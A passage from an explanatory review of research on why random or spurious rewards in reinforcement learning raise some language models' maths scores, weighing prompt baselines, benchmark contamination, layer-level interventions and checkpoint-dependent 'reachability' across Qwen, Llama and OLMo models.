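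Format also changes early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features inside a model during training and found that about 86% of their total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, with formatting changing first. Reasoning improved more slowly. Over 2,000 further steps of training past an apparent plateau, accuracy under a lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A run of 300 steps may therefore be long enough to fix a model's format but too short to show much else.

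### How much a better prompt would supply

If training mostly makes a model use habits it already has, a good prompt might do the same without training. For example, the Latin filler prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had found similar swings three months earlier. They varied the template, the fixed text that surrounds each question and marks it as a message to an assistant:

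| What the model received | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek's R1 | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| The bare question | 61.8% | 69.0% |

Both models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question looks more like the training text than a formatted one does. They warn that an unsuitable template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, and that reinforcement learning then only restores it. If a template destroyed all of that ability, the 7B model would start at zero and could gain 69 points just by recovering it.

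The smaller model's results also weaken the evidence from the forced sentence about Python. That sentence brought the model to 60.4%, but the bare question, which doesn't mention code, brought it to 61.8%. The forced sentence may have helped partly by moving the model away from the poor start that the default template gave it.

Chandak and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the papers they checked. They compared the untrained models' scores reported in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on training with one example, with official figures or standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported scores that were far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured score. They blame ordinary settings such as the sampling temperature, the limit on response length and the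 way the grader extracts answers.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, their corrected starting score is 64.3%. The gains shrink considerably if it, or the score from one of the other prompts, replaces the original 49.4%:

| Starting point | Untrained accuracy | Gain left for random rewards | Gain left for correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 9.2 | 16.9 |
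| Standardised evaluation | 64.3% | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Latin filler text | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| The bare question | 69.0% | 1.8 | 9.5 |

Going by the last three rows, a better prompt would produce 70% to 92% of the gain from random rewards and half to two-thirds of the gain from correct rewards. The format-reward run, which finished at 63.2%, would show no gain over any of these three baselines.

A fair objection to the critique is that it compares scores from different set-ups. Runs that started from three different prompts ended at similar scores, so a better evaluation is unlikely to add 15 points to the trained model as well and keep the gain as large as before. The filler text gives too high a baseline, since other random passages did not always help. The standardised score of 64.3% is a fairer baseline, and random rewards improve on it by about six or seven points.

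## Whether the gain is recall of memorised answers

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have read the MATH-500 problems, along with their solutions, long before anyone trained it on random rewards. Wu and colleagues, who released their paper in July 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that this is the main reason why spurious rewards work on Qwen. Their argument has three steps:

1. During pretraining, the model memorised many benchmark problems and their solutions.
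2. Its score before reinforcement learning understates what it can recall, because the chat template around each question gets in the way.
3. Any training that teaches the model the expected format and makes it more confident then releases the stored answers, even if the reward is random.

If this is right, the model should not improve on questions it cannot have seen.

Wu and colleagues explain the third step by clipping's bias towards likely tokens, since a memorised answer has a high probability from the start. But if clipping doesn't cause the gains, as Chen and colleagues argue, something else must lead the model to produce the memorised answers. Learning to finish a solution and box the result might be enough.

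### Completing a question from its opening words

To find out what the models had memorised, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first part of benchmark questions and had it continue the text, always choosing the most likely next token. They counted a continuation as a success only if it matched the rest of the question exactly.

One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", exactly as in the benchmark, and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question, about divisors. The opening words are not enough to infer the rest of the question, so the problem must have been in Qwen's training data.

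With the first 60% of each question, the models completed the following shares:

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

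A model can guess some endings when little of the question is missing. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, which are newer than its training data. Given 60%, it completed none of them, so guessing can't explain how it completed 273 of the 500 MATH questions from the same share of the text. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised MATH questions, though not necessarily their answers.

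A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. The base version of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, but the version Alibaba trained further as an assistant completed only 5.8%. The later training probably made the model less likely to continue a text word for word, rather than erasing the questions from its memory.

A model can remember a question without remembering its answer, so Wu and colleagues also checked how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is unfair to Llama, because the same base model got only 1.6% right when it saw the whole question. A fairer comparison is Llama's instruction-tuned version, which got 43.6% of the full questions right in the same setting and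 15.0% of the shortened ones.

The contrast is clearer on AIME. Averaged over 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18.3% of the 2024 problems when given the full text and still solved 14.2% when given only the first 40%. On the 2025 exam, the same cut lowered its score from 6.9% to zero. But the model may have recalled the rest of each 2024 question and then solved it, rather than recalled the answer. Its continuations contained coherent reasoning and sometimes Python code, which suggests that it was trained on worked solutions and not just a list of answers.

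### How the template hides recall

The same tests support the second step. Wu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template:

| Share of the question shown | No template | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| 80% | 63.8% | 29.2% |
| 60% | 53.6% | 20.2% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 10.0% |

The model did almost as well when given 40% of a question without the template as when given the whole question inside it. The template may exaggerate the loss of recall, because it marks the cut-off text as a finished message, which the model is more likely to answer than to complete.

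Wu and colleagues also repeated the training runs on MATH-500 and found that random rewards and wrong majority-vote labels noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With training, its accuracy converged to about what the untrained model achieved without a template. They take this as a sign of recall, but a poor template also lowers accuracy when a model works out its answers instead of recalling them.

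### Arithmetic that no model has seen

To test the prediction about unseen questions, Wu and colleagues used problems from their arithmetic generator, RandomCalculation. It starts with the integers 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then joins two expressions by randomly adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Joining adds a step, so two expressions of two steps each make one of five. The generator produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

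One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. The model would almost never match all those digits, so a reward of 1 or 0 would leave most GRPO groups with no correct rollouts and no update. Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the relative error. For the problem above, it works out as follows:

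| Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 8586.00036544592 | 1 |
| 8586 | 0.9998 |
| 8600 | 0.499 |
| 4293 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing each time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. They show two runs with random rewards for each length. In these, the model was unstable and improved slightly at most, with no reliable gain at either length. Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

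Wu and colleagues consider one rival explanation, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy updates. They reason that random rewards should then also work on clean problems, and they conclude that their results rule this explanation out.

### Whether the comparison is fair

That conclusion is too strong, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in much more than contamination. A typical competition problem has a short answer and several possible solutions, so a model can gain by choosing a better method or by finishing its solution. A RandomCalculation problem with ten steps of arithmetic and long decimals leaves little choice of method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also good at competition problems and poor at this task, so the experiment doesn't test whether random rewards help a model on uncontaminated problems it is good at.

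Spurious rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems, which suggests that difficulty matters. No model could have memorised either set, so contamination can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains to learning the format.

The graded reward is less of a problem for the training. Random rewards don't depend on the model's answer under any grading rule, so the random-reward runs received no worse a signal than they would have on MATH-500. The correct-reward runs received a richer signal, which widens the gap between the two. Grading also changes what the results mean, because Wu and colleagues plot the average reward, not the share of problems solved. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model got half the answers exactly right, or that its answers were always roughly the right size but never correct.

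The collapse under inverted rewards is weak evidence for or against memorisation. If the trainer subtracts the graded reward from 1, an answer of 0 to the problem above earns the full reward, so the model can score well by writing almost any badly wrong number.

Wu and colleagues add that training changed the model's responses less on MATH-500 than on ten-step arithmetic. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the wording before and after training overlapped. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic. With correct rewards, it was 0.56 and 0.19. The gap is similar in both cases, so most of it comes from the task. Two attempts at a long calculation soon contain different digits, whether or not the model remembers anything.

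A better test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes closer to this, but it has only 30 problems and is much harder than MATH-500. Spurious rewards helped less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards and tried to find where the trained version retrieves its answers.

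Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while that of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern in Qwen as a shortcut from question to stored answer, which formed while the model's general grasp of language weakened.

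The model has 28 layers, each with an attention part that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part that researchers widely regard as the main store of facts. To find which layers were responsible for the improvement, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. Copying the feed-forward activations reproduced more of it than copying the attention activations. Copying worked well up to layer 20 but much less well at layer 21.

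Since copying also worked in the early layers, this test alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing questions the model had learned to answer with questions it had always answered correctly. The model's internal states for the two groups diverged fastest in these three layers. They therefore describe layers 18 to 20 as an anchor that triggers recall, and the layers from 21 onwards as adapters that turn the signal into an answer.

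### What happened when they intervened

Yan and colleagues then restored the original feed-forward weights in selected layers of the trained model. They tested it on "leaked" questions, which they defined as those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Model | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked Minerva Math questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After spurious training | 98% | 88% |
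| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

The original model should, by definition, have got all of these questions wrong, but it scored 78% on the MATH-500 group. It could apparently answer most of them when tested again, so the label "leaked" is doubtful.

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and restoring layers 21 and 22 removed 6. Since the first test changed three layers and the second two, the loss per layer was 4 points and 3 points respectively. On Minerva Math, it was about 5 points per layer in both tests. This is weak evidence that layers 18 to 20 have a special role.

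In the reverse test, keeping only the trained layers 18 to 22 and restoring all the others gave 46% on Minerva Math, below the original model's 50%, so the supposed circuit can't produce the improvement alone. Yan and colleagues accept that neither group of layers is sufficient by itself and that the shortcut is partly spread through the model.

They also strengthened or weakened ten neurons in a layer while the model was answering. The effect was greatest in layer 18, where weakening the neurons lowered accuracy on contaminated tests by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. The changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. However, the selection favoured neurons that promote tokens in the correct answer, so strengthening them could help a model that had worked out the answer just as much as one that had remembered it.

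The most practical test uses a detector that reads layer 19 and weakens the suspect neurons only when it detects recall. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, but none of the 30 questions in AIME 2025 or the 100 in LiveMathBench. With the intervention, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. Even if all 19 were recalled, most of the improvement remained, including at least 60 of the 79 flagged answers.

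The effect was larger in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced correct answers from 15 to 1 on a set of 38 questions. This supports the claim that these layers matter in the Qwen2.5-Math models, although the set is small. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is less clear, because the model completes many benchmark questions from memory, but copying its activations didn't produce the pattern seen in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

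### Recall or a familiar kind of problem

The interventions show that some of the improvement on MATH-500 depends on parts of the model that seem to matter less on newer tests, as we would expect if the model were recalling answers. But the same parts might match a familiar kind of problem to a suitable method, or make the model give an answer it had already reached.

The results on Minerva Math make the recall interpretation harder to accept. Yan and colleagues treat the benchmark as contaminated because training with spurious rewards raised scores on it so much, and the layer tests had large effects there. But when given 60% of the text of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272. Either the model has memorised the answers without the wording of the questions, or these layers do something other than recall.

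Changing the numbers in a question would show whether a model has memorised the answer or the method, because only the method would still work. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate after such changes, so at least some of its ability on well-known benchmarks is more than recall of final answers. Running the same test on the trained model, with and without the interventions in layers 18 to 20, would show much more directly what those layers do.

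Even Yan and colleagues don't attribute every gain to memory. Training improved the model slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training improved the format of its solutions and brought out abilities it already had.

### Gains that memorised answers cannot explain

Other experiments found larger gains on clean questions. *Mirage or Method?* applied the completion test to the Operation tasks in KOR-Bench, a reasoning test that relies as little as possible on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could complete a single question, even when given 80% of its text. Random rewards still raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 53.6%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. Memorised questions are therefore a very unlikely explanation. Part of the gain may come from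 better formatting, since a format reward alone added 10.0 points for Qwen and 8.4 for Llama.

Mao and colleagues also found large gains from random rewards in some OLMo checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic. Chen and colleagues saw an improvement in a distilled Llama model, which shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. That improvement was on MATH-500, however, so it doesn't rule out contamination.

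Contamination probably explains much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500. The model can complete 273 of the questions from partial text, far more than the 107 extra problems it solved after training on random rewards. It has therefore memorised enough for recall to account for the whole gain, though it is less certain that recall does. *Checking the Checkers* leaves open whether the cause is contamination, clipping or model strength, because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

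A simple check would be to compare the gain on those 273 questions with the gain on the other 227. If recall explains the whole gain, the models should hardly improve on the 227. Even if that happened, recall would not explain the gains on KOR-Bench and new arithmetic, because the models had no memorised answers to those questions.

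## Why some starting models gain and others do not

Under the same random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually improved, while the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested mostly did not. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to model strength. A model that already answers most of its training questions correctly produces few wrong rollouts for random rewards to reinforce, so those rewards should do less harm.

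### How much damage a coin toss does

Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. A perfect checker gives each of them a reward of 1, and the group's average is n/G. Summed over the correct rollouts, reward minus average comes to

n · (1 − n/G) = n(G − n)/G

This is the ideal signal in favour of correct answers. A coin toss usually produces a smaller sum, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall damage. They show that

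expected damage = n(G − n)/G

For groups of 16, the formula gives:

| Correct rollouts | Ideal signal | Expected damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

A model that gets 14 rollouts right suffers less than half the damage of one that gets 8 right, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that stronger models are more likely to improve. But a model that gets only 2 right suffers as little damage as one that gets 14 right, so low damage can't explain why a model improves.

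The damage from the coin toss has the same formula as the ideal signal. On average, the coin toss therefore cancels the whole signal and does not push the model towards correct answers, whether the model is strong or weak.

Chen and colleagues add that the kind of damage depends on the model's strength. Each wrong rollout that is rewarded adds n/G to the damage, and each correct one that isn't adds (G − n)/G. On average, a group with 14 correct rollouts out of 16 has one rewarded wrong rollout, which adds 0.875, and seven unrewarded correct ones, which add 0.125 each. Most reward errors for a strong model are therefore correct answers that go unrewarded. This is because nearly all its answers are correct, and it doesn't change the total damage.

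The model is better at explaining training stability. In it, the damage varies most between groups when half the rollouts are correct, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that training was much smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those near 50%.

### Stronger models and harder questions

The experiments support a link between a model's starting strength and its gain better than the formula does. R1-Distill-Llama-8B started at 65.6% on MATH-500, and with clipping it gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much.

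How strong a model is also depends on the questions. Chen and colleagues found that on past AIME problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated like a random walk, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily in the early passes. So a model that gains on easier questions may not gain on harder ones, even with the same coin-flip reward.

The stronger models, however, could write up to 8,192 tokens per rollout, about twice what Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle. Reasoning models tend to write at length, so even this limit may have cut off some of their solutions. If so, learning to finish sooner would raise their scores even if they got no better at mathematics.

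Contamination may have helped the distilled Llama too. Chen and colleagues say its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, although elsewhere they call the Llama family uncontaminated.

### Two models trained on the same rollouts

If the number of correct rollouts alone determined how a model responds to training, two models trained on the same rollouts and rewards should respond alike. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the first stage of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training. On 200 newly generated arithmetic word problems, the earlier checkpoint scored 2.5% and the later one scored 13.5%.

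Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint generate four rollouts for each of 500 training questions and assigned the rewards by coin toss. They then trained each checkpoint separately on each of the two sets of rollouts. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, a small set of added parameters that started with the same values in both models. They repeated the procedure 16 times, for a total of 64 runs.

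| Source of rollouts | Model trained | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | End of first stage | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of first stage | Early mid-training | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of first stage | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set, although the coin had rewarded the same correct and wrong rollouts for both models. Clipping can't explain the difference, because these runs didn't use it.

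The averages depend on a few lucky runs. Without the run that reached 80%, the mean gain of 4.5 points would be 0.4, and nine of the 16 runs in that row ended below their starting score. Only one of the six tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved more, whether up or down, on the first set of rollouts. This is good evidence that the checkpoint is easier to change, but weaker evidence that it is more likely to improve.

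The choice of scorer also matters a great deal. Base models often answer a question and then invent another one, and the main scorer could pick up a number from the invented question. Mao and colleagues therefore tried a second scorer that stops reading where a new question begins:

| Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean after first set of rollouts | Mean after second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | 41.5% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
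| Early mid-training | 14.5% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

By this measure, the initially stronger checkpoint got worse and the weaker one improved, the opposite of what the strength account predicts. Even after training, the mid-training checkpoint's average was slightly below the earlier checkpoint's score before training. Random rewards may have restored an ability that early mid-training had disturbed, though Mao and colleagues had not validated the second scorer.

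### Reachability

A current score is therefore a poor guide to what further training will do. Mao and colleagues propose to measure reachability, which is how far a given model can improve under a stated training procedure, supply of information and budget. Their definition is

Reach_B(θ) = sup_A E[score(A_B(θ))]

The room for improvement of a starting model θ is the highest average score that any training procedure A from an agreed set can achieve within the training budget B, minus the model's current score. A_B(θ) is the model that A produces within that budget, E is the average over chance events such as coin tosses, and sup is the highest such average across the set.

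Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure a starting model's room for improvement under training procedures that never consult the correct answers. Random-reward training qualifies because its rewards carry no information about correctness. Other allowed procedures might improve the model more, so the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on the room for improvement.

That bound is useful only when the gain is positive. The room for improvement can never be below zero, because leaving a model unchanged also requires no correct answers. If random rewards make a model worse, the result doesn't show how much a better procedure could improve it.

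Models with the same starting score can gain very different amounts from the same training. Two early OLMo 2 checkpoints, one taken after 462 billion tokens of pretraining and the other after 839 billion, both got 3.5% of the arithmetic problems right. After the same training with correct rewards, the first averaged 5.3% and the second 31.1%.

### Three stages in the growth of a model

Mao and colleagues repeated the test on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, with four runs per checkpoint under correct rewards and eight under random ones. They distinguish three stages:

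| Stage | Example checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | After 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | End of first stage | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |

The dormant stage is the easiest to explain, because a correct reward can strengthen a correct rollout only if the model produces one. If a model is right 0.5% of the time and writes four rollouts per question, only about 2% of groups contain a correct one. Over 500 updates, that makes about ten useful groups.

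Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this threshold with a simpler task in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B began at 0.5% and reached only 10%, and models that never produced the quotation did not learn it. When the reward also gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached 49%.

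The move from the receptive to the autodidactic stage is harder to interpret. OLMo 2's mid-training data include the GSM8K training questions and other material in the same style, so the model had just been trained on the kind of problem in the test. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same time. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model has begun to combine its knowledge and skills, but recent training on similar problems could be enough to explain the move.

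The stages also depend on the task, so a checkpoint can be receptive for one task and dormant for another. With correct rewards, the OLMo 2 checkpoint at 462 billion tokens reached 97% on questions about where invented people lived, but at most 8.5% on arithmetic. On Python programming, neither reward helped much before mid-training.

Other models followed part of the same sequence. OLMo 3 7B responded to correct rewards by the end of its first training stage, and random rewards raised its average from 30.0% to 47.7% at a late mid-training checkpoint. SmolLM2-1.7B improved under correct rewards at its last tested checkpoint but never gained much from random ones.

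Mao and colleagues found a similar order with supervised fine-tuning. Complete worked solutions helped earlier checkpoints, while solutions with the numbers hidden worked best on later ones. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use coin-toss rewards, groups or clipping, so the order may not depend on GRPO. The comparison is rough because they had no scores for individual fine-tuning runs.

### How unstable the last stage is

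The gain of 26.8 points comes from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. The effect then disappeared and returned as mid-training continued:

| Billions of tokens into mid-training | Starting accuracy | Mean change, random rewards | Best final accuracy | Runs ending at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5% | +26.8 | 77.5% | 4 of 8 |
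| 9 | 19.0% | +3.6 | 78.0% | 2 of 8 |
| 13 | 19.0% | −11.8 | 20.0% | 0 of 8 |
| 17 | 19.5% | −8.3 | 28.5% | 0 of 8 |
| 21 | 26.0% | +13.3 | 89.5% | 3 of 8 |
| 26 | 23.5% | −8.8 | 32.5% | 0 of 8 |
| 30 | 15.5% | +1.0 | 51.5% | 1 of 8 |
| 34 | 14.5% | +9.4 | 40.5% | 0 of 8 |
| 38 | 21.0% | +1.5 | 82.0% | 1 of 8 |
| 42 | 11.5% | +20.4 | 81.5% | 3 of 8 |
| 47 | 18.5% | +3.4 | 67.5% | 1 of 8 |
| 50 | 20.5% | −6.7 | 23.5% | 0 of 8 |

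The average change across these twelve checkpoints is about +3.7 points, slightly less than the +4.3 at the end of the first stage, where random rewards supposedly do little. Judged by average gain, which the definition of reachability uses, mid-training as a whole is not a separate stage.

Of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs from earlier checkpoints. Mid-training seems to make a large gain possible, though still unlikely.

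Many gains also disappeared before training ended. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but 20 of those later fell back below 50%. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. One run scored 90.5% at step 100 and 3.0% at the end. By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its gains in the runs by Shao and colleagues.

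Some of the improvement probably comes from how the models end their answers. All 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50% under a strict scorer that required the answer on a separate, marked line, and 11 scored zero. These models gave correct numbers but did not use the requested format. A model that used to generate another question after its answer can also gain under the main scorer just by stopping there.

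The comparison between the two rewards is also imperfect because the random-reward runs included a small extra term in the training objective, and its effect doesn't necessarily average to zero. That term can't be the only cause of the gains, since the experiment with shared rollouts left it out.

### Why OLMo 2 did not gain in the earlier experiments

Shao and colleagues found no substantial gain from random rewards in OLMo 2 7B. They started from the finished base model. Of these checkpoints, the one after 50 billion tokens of mid-training is closest to that model. Across the eight runs from this checkpoint, accuracy fell on average, and no run ended above 23.5%.

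Mao and colleagues later added 24 more runs from the same checkpoint. Over all 32, average accuracy fell from 20.5% to 14.0%. Three runs gained more than ten points, while 15 ended at 5% or lower. Only about one run in ten from this checkpoint would therefore show a large gain, so the two sets of results are compatible.

The experiments also differed in their tasks and settings. Shao and colleagues tested competition problems and sampled 16 rollouts per question, while Mao and colleagues tested simple word problems and sampled four. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, only about 11% of which counted as gains. Their best runs therefore don't establish that OLMo 2 reliably benefits from random rewards.

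### Training on random tokens instead of questions

Gains depend on the training prompts as well as the starting model. Mao and colleagues started from the last mid-training checkpoint and changed the training questions, but still tested the model on real arithmetic problems. Four of the five conditions kept an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer.

| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best | Gained more than 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
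|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real question | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and question with its words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

One model's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% with the instruction, even though its training contained no real questions and no information about which answers were correct. Every score recorded without the instruction stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

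The 68.5% figure is the best of 32 runs, and the mean for that condition is below the starting score. The difference between four large gains and none could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The difference is much firmer for changes of more than ten points in either direction, which occurred in half of the runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it.

The instruction probably makes the model write something like a worked solution even when there is nothing to solve. Random updates then change how it writes solutions, sometimes for the better. Without the instruction, the updates change how it continues a string of gibberish, which has little to do with arithmetic. Scores stayed flat in those runs even though the adapters changed by at least as much.

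For the prompts without the instruction, Mao and colleagues also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer" from the random tokens, so some of the effect could come from those hints rather than the instruction.

The best run, which produced a large gain, trained the model on unrelated exam questions. For example, when asked how much change someone gets from $84 after buying three pages at $8 each, the trained model correctly worked out $60. But it never marked its final answer as instructed, so its strict score was zero.

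Other models also changed more with the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 44%, and its eight runs ended between 0% and 91.5% with the instruction and between 43% and 51% without it. One Llama 3.1 8B run reached 64% with the instruction, but the average for that condition fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on narrow and broad sets of real prompts, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The narrow sets contained 100 mathematics questions. For Qwen, the broad set was 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For OLMo 3, it was 10,000 prompts split evenly between mathematics, code and following instructions.

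| Starting model | Narrow prompts | Broad prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics improved | Little change on MATH, decline on AMC |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, other tests held up | All three tests collapsed around step 400 |

The other two tests for OLMo 3 were MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. With narrow prompts, scores on both fell by only two or three points.

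Clay and colleagues explain the results through entropy. On broad prompts, random rewards strengthen many kinds of responses, so the model's choices spread out and its abilities decline in general. On narrow prompts, random rewards make the model more confident in the responses it already tends to write. In their view, this helps if those responses are mostly right and harms the model if they are mostly wrong.

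OLMo 3 is a problem for both that explanation and Chen and colleagues' strength account. It solved 86% of GSM8K before training, so its answers to such questions were already mostly correct, yet it lost more than half of its accuracy. The 100 training questions may have been much harder than GSM8K, in which case training could have reinforced wrong ways of answering that carried over to easier problems.

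Another complication is that the narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad ones 10,000, so the model saw each narrow prompt far more often. Clay and colleagues think this repetition drives a model back towards its existing habits. But repetition can't be essential to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement, because the model also improved when Shao and colleagues trained it on a much larger set of mathematics questions.

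The random-token experiment supports the broader claim that prompts determine which behaviour the random updates change. In both studies, mathematical performance improved little when the prompts did not consistently require mathematics. However, OLMo 2 reached 86.5% after training on exam questions from many non-mathematical subjects, as long as a mathematics instruction came before each one, so Clay and colleagues go too far in saying that spurious rewards help only when the prompts are narrow. The kind of response requested in a prompt may matter more than the prompt's subject.

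The two studies also reached opposite results with OLMo 3. Mao and colleagues' mid-training checkpoint started at 30.0% and often improved, whereas Clay and colleagues' fine-tuned model started at 86% on similar problems and got much worse. Fine-tuning had probably already taught the second model to finish its solutions and present its answers properly, so random updates had little room to improve it and could easily make it worse. This would also explain why Shao and colleagues found almost no gains in models already trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled Llama, which improved despite extensive earlier fine-tuning, is the main exception, unless it gained mostly by learning to finish within the length limit.

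## Rewards that are partly wrong or come from the model itself

Many trainers base rewards on a checker that makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average. In one test on MATH-500, a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives it a J of about 0.5.

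### How random errors weaken the signal

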